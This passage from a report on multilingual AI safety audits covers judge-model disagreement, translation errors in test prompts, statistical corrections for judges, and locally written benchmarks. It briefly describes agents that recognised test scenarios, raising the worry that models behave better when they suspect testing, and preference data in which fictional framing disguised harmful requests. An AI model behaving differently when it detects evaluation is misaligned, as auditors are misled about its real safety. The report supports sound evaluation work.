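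The judge's errors don't follow the amount of data available in a language. Swahili has much less data than Japanese, yet it is one of the four languages with little disagreement. Part of the ranking may come from the test itself, because different people graded each language and the Cantonese set left out jailbreaking, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages. The disagreement figures may also be too low. After feedback from this exercise, the institutes kept the judge's verdicts off the main grading sheet in a later one. This suggests that the first graders had seen the verdicts and may have been swayed by them.

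The judge and the human graders disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the test.

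#### The same exercise with agents

The institutes then tested two models as agents, with simulated tools, on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that, depending on the language, one automated judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and another on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, which fits the expected pattern better than the chat results do. Seah and colleagues warn that 156 tasks per language are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

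Translation errors can also break the tools an agent uses in a test. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool that looks it up, the tool returns an error, and the agent may look safe only because it couldn't complete the harmful task. The institutes reviewed the translations by hand but couldn't test every translated function.

Some agents noticed that the situation was artificial. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number, complied but remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. In English, the graders found at least two such cases for one model and five for the other, but they didn't count them in other languages. If a model recognizes tests more easily in English and behaves better when it does, an audit will exaggerate how much safer English speakers are. Realistic tools and prompts modelled on real conversations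 reduce this risk.

### When a prompt changes in translation

Many multilingual safety tests are machine translations of English ones. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found that many used automatic translation with no human check. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) warns that a translation model may change the meaning of a harmful prompt even when it doesn't refuse to translate it.

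Human translation doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Native translators are supposed to have translated the prompts in MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 of its translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and 11% had noticeable problems or worse. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, but a grader who goes by the English label might mark the answer unsafe. A grader who reads only the answer would mark it safe, and the audit would count this as resistance to a harmful request, although the model never received one.

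Such errors can matter even when most translations are good. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used a model to check 296 translated requests in each of four lower-resource languages. The model rated 93.6% to 100% of the requests in each language as keeping their harmful intent. In the language with the lowest rate, 19 requests had lost that intent, more than the 12 unsafe answers expected in English in the audit above.

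Zhang and colleagues offer a way to find suspicious prompts. They borrowed it from educational testing, where it helps to identify exam questions that are unfair to one group of students:

P(safe answer) = σ( α_i [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

Here θ_j is how safe model j is overall, and δ_jL is how much safer or less safe it is in language L. β_i is how hard prompt i is to handle safely in English, γ_L is how much harder language L makes all prompts, and τ_iL is the extra difficulty of prompt i in language L. α_i measures how well prompt i separates safer models from less safe ones. Prompts with an unusually large τ_iL are worth rechecking with a native speaker. Rechecking the 50 most extreme cases revealed six severe mistranslations.

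Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations probably don't account for most differences between languages. The method also assumes that some prompts are about equally difficult in every language, and uses 40 of them as fixed points. If a translator had softened every Swahili prompt to the same degree, τ would not reveal it.

Accurate translations can still carry English or American references. Native speakers found cultural mismatches, such as a mention of the FBI or a US Social Security number, in 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ values. Vij and colleagues noticed that English names left in translated prompts produced mixed-language text, which tests something other than the intended language. Replacing the references can also cause problems. The Canadian team translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but graded the answers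 for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the requests were no longer harmful.

### When an answer is hard to judge

A model that handles a language poorly may give an answer too garbled to help anyone. When one model in the joint test was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's parent, it wrote about a film star and switched into English partway through.

How the auditor counts invalid, garbled answers can change the result a great deal. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) gives a judge's grades for Llama 3 8B on MultiJail. In English, 9 of 314 answers were unsafe and none were invalid. In Swahili, 129 of 311 were unsafe and 94 were invalid. The Swahili unsafe-answer rate is 41% if the auditor counts invalid answers as harmless and 59% if the auditor leaves them out. The lower figure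 is closer to the harm done today, while the higher one shows what could happen if the developer improves the model's Swahili without improving its safety. An audit should report both figures and the share of invalid answers.

Many audits use AI models as judges, but few researchers have checked how well these judges work outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mentioned such judges in the main archive of language-processing research. Only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of those relied on a single judge.

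High agreement between a judge and people can be misleading when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose both call 97% of answers safe. They would agree on about 94% by luck alone, so agreement on 95% is hardly better than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example it is about 0.14, and the judge caught only one in six of the answers that people considered unsafe.

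Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, where they gave six judge models the same answers in English and five other languages. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, the judges agreed about safety 74% of the time in English, but their score on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa was −0.04, which is about the level expected by chance. On violence and other openly harmful subjects, the score was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu. An automated judge might therefore be good enough for the clinic's questions about weapons but not for its questions about medicines.

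Other checks have gone better. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators graded 3,000 answers about South Asian subjects and agreed with the judge at a kappa of 0.64. Zhang and colleagues report 0.80 to 0.83 across ten languages, but they sampled only 30 answers per language, and the human graders relied on Google Translate for most languages.

A judge that works better in one language than in another can create a gap or hide one. If s is the true share of unsafe answers, R the share of those that the judge catches and F the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, then the measured rate is

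m = sR + (1 − s)F

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests unsafely in both English and Swahili, and a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in each language. If the judge catches 95% of unsafe answers in English but only 60% in Swahili, the audit will report unsafe rates of 10.4% for English and 6.9% for Swahili. Swahili speakers would appear to be better protected. An auditor who knows the share of unsafe answers the judge catches (R) and the share of safe answers it wrongly flags (F) in each language can calculate the true unsafe rate (s) from the reported rate (m) with s = (m − F)/(R − F).

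To estimate the judge's errors, native speakers must regrade some of the answers it passed as well as those it flagged, because the unsafe answers it missed are among the passes. If the judge passed 550 answers and people find 2 unsafe ones in a random 100 of these, it probably missed about 11, though the true number could be over 30. Translating answers into English before judging them may also help. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which this approach detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages.

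### Tests that start from local harms

Even a perfect translation covers only the harms that the English test's writers thought of. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or disappear. It calls translated tests a necessary but not sufficient first step.

Several teams have built tests from local material. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) covers seven Southeast Asian languages, and native speakers from each country wrote or checked every example. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) covers ten African languages. Its conversations are based on questions from experts on social and political life in African communities, and each has a written policy and a label showing whether the model's reply broke it. The written policy makes grading depend less on one person's idea of harm. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026)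 defines 25 kinds of harm for each country, based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws.

But such tests can make it harder to compare languages. If a model does worse on Kenyan questions in Swahili than on American questions in English, the Kenyan questions may just be harder. *SEA-SafeguardBench* deals with this by pairing each example with an English version, so an auditor can ask about the same local harm in two languages. The clinic could use matched prompts to measure the gap between languages. It could also use a local set, including questions about remedies sold in Mombasa, to look for unexpected failures.

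The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include several leading AI developers, gives similar advice in its July 2026 brief. It recommends tests that native speakers write from scratch and warns against relying only on machine translation. It advises developers to validate automated judges separately for each language and culture, and to report results by language, dialect or script, type of harm, and disagreement between graders, rather than combining everything into one score. The brief also recommends testing the bare model and the finished product separately to find where each failure arises.

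No developer can test thousands of languages thoroughly, so the brief suggests tiers: full testing for priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum safety standard for the rest. Tests for ways around a model's safeguards should cover more languages, because an attacker can use any language. The brief covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, not needless refusals or bad everyday advice. Practice lags behind its recommendations, as Anthropic's single combined figure for seven languages shows.

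### What only the developer can find out

An outside audit of a commercial model could show that Swahili speakers get more unsafe answers, but the cause might be too few Swahili prompts, badly translated ones, weak pretraining or a filter that works poorly in Swahili. The developer has the data and the earlier versions of the model, so it can test these explanations.

The easiest check is for the developer to compare each language's share of the safety data with its share of conversations and its error rates. If Swahili has 2% of the conversations and 0.02% of the safety data, that is a clear shortage, and records of what the filters removed would show whether they caused it. But the comparison doesn't prove that the shortage caused the unsafe answers, because languages with little safety data usually have little pretraining data too. It is better for ruling out explanations. If Swahili had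 as many good safety prompts as Portuguese and still did much worse, a simple shortage could not be the main reason.

To measure the effect of the Swahili safety prompts, the developer has to retrain. It trains two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with the prompts and one with an equal amount of other safety data in their place. If the copies differ by more than repeated runs do, the swap caused the difference. This shows how much the existing prompts contribute. The developer can also add prompts to test whether more would help, or replace translated prompts with the same number of prompts originally written in Swahili to test whether quality is the problem.

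The same method can separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining. Suppose adding Swahili safety prompts cuts unsafe answers from 20% to 15% in the ordinary model, but from 18% to 5% in a version with extra Swahili pretraining. Then neither kind of data would be enough alone. Researchers can run such experiments on open models, but only a company can run them on its own commercial model. Full-size runs are expensive, so the company would probably use a smaller version. The result might then not hold for the large one, as happened with the RefusEU mixtures.

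A newer approach is to predict a model's behaviour from the data before training. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* runs preference data through a model whose internal concepts researchers have already identified. The concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones indicate what DPO will strengthen or weaken. Goodfire, which sells the tool, reports that the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what models learned (R² = 0.9).

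Goodfire applied the method to Olmo's preference data, which has about 260,000 pairs, including thousands of safety examples. It found that training on this data still made models more likely to answer harmful requests. It traced part of the problem to pairs where a fictional setting disguised a dangerous request and the preferred answer complied.

To test the method, Goodfire planted mentions of goblins in the preferred answers, and the trained model brought up goblins in about half of its replies. The method found the planted examples, and correcting for them removed the behavior. The method worked less well on invented web links, which became less frequent but stayed above their earlier level.

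This evidence is more specific than the evidence from an ordinary retraining experiment. If a developer predicts that certain examples will make the model less safe in Swahili, and training with and without them confirms this, the developer has found which prompts are responsible as well as which language they affect. Goodfire's published cases concern topics such as physics and fiction, so they don't show whether the method can predict a gap between groups of users.
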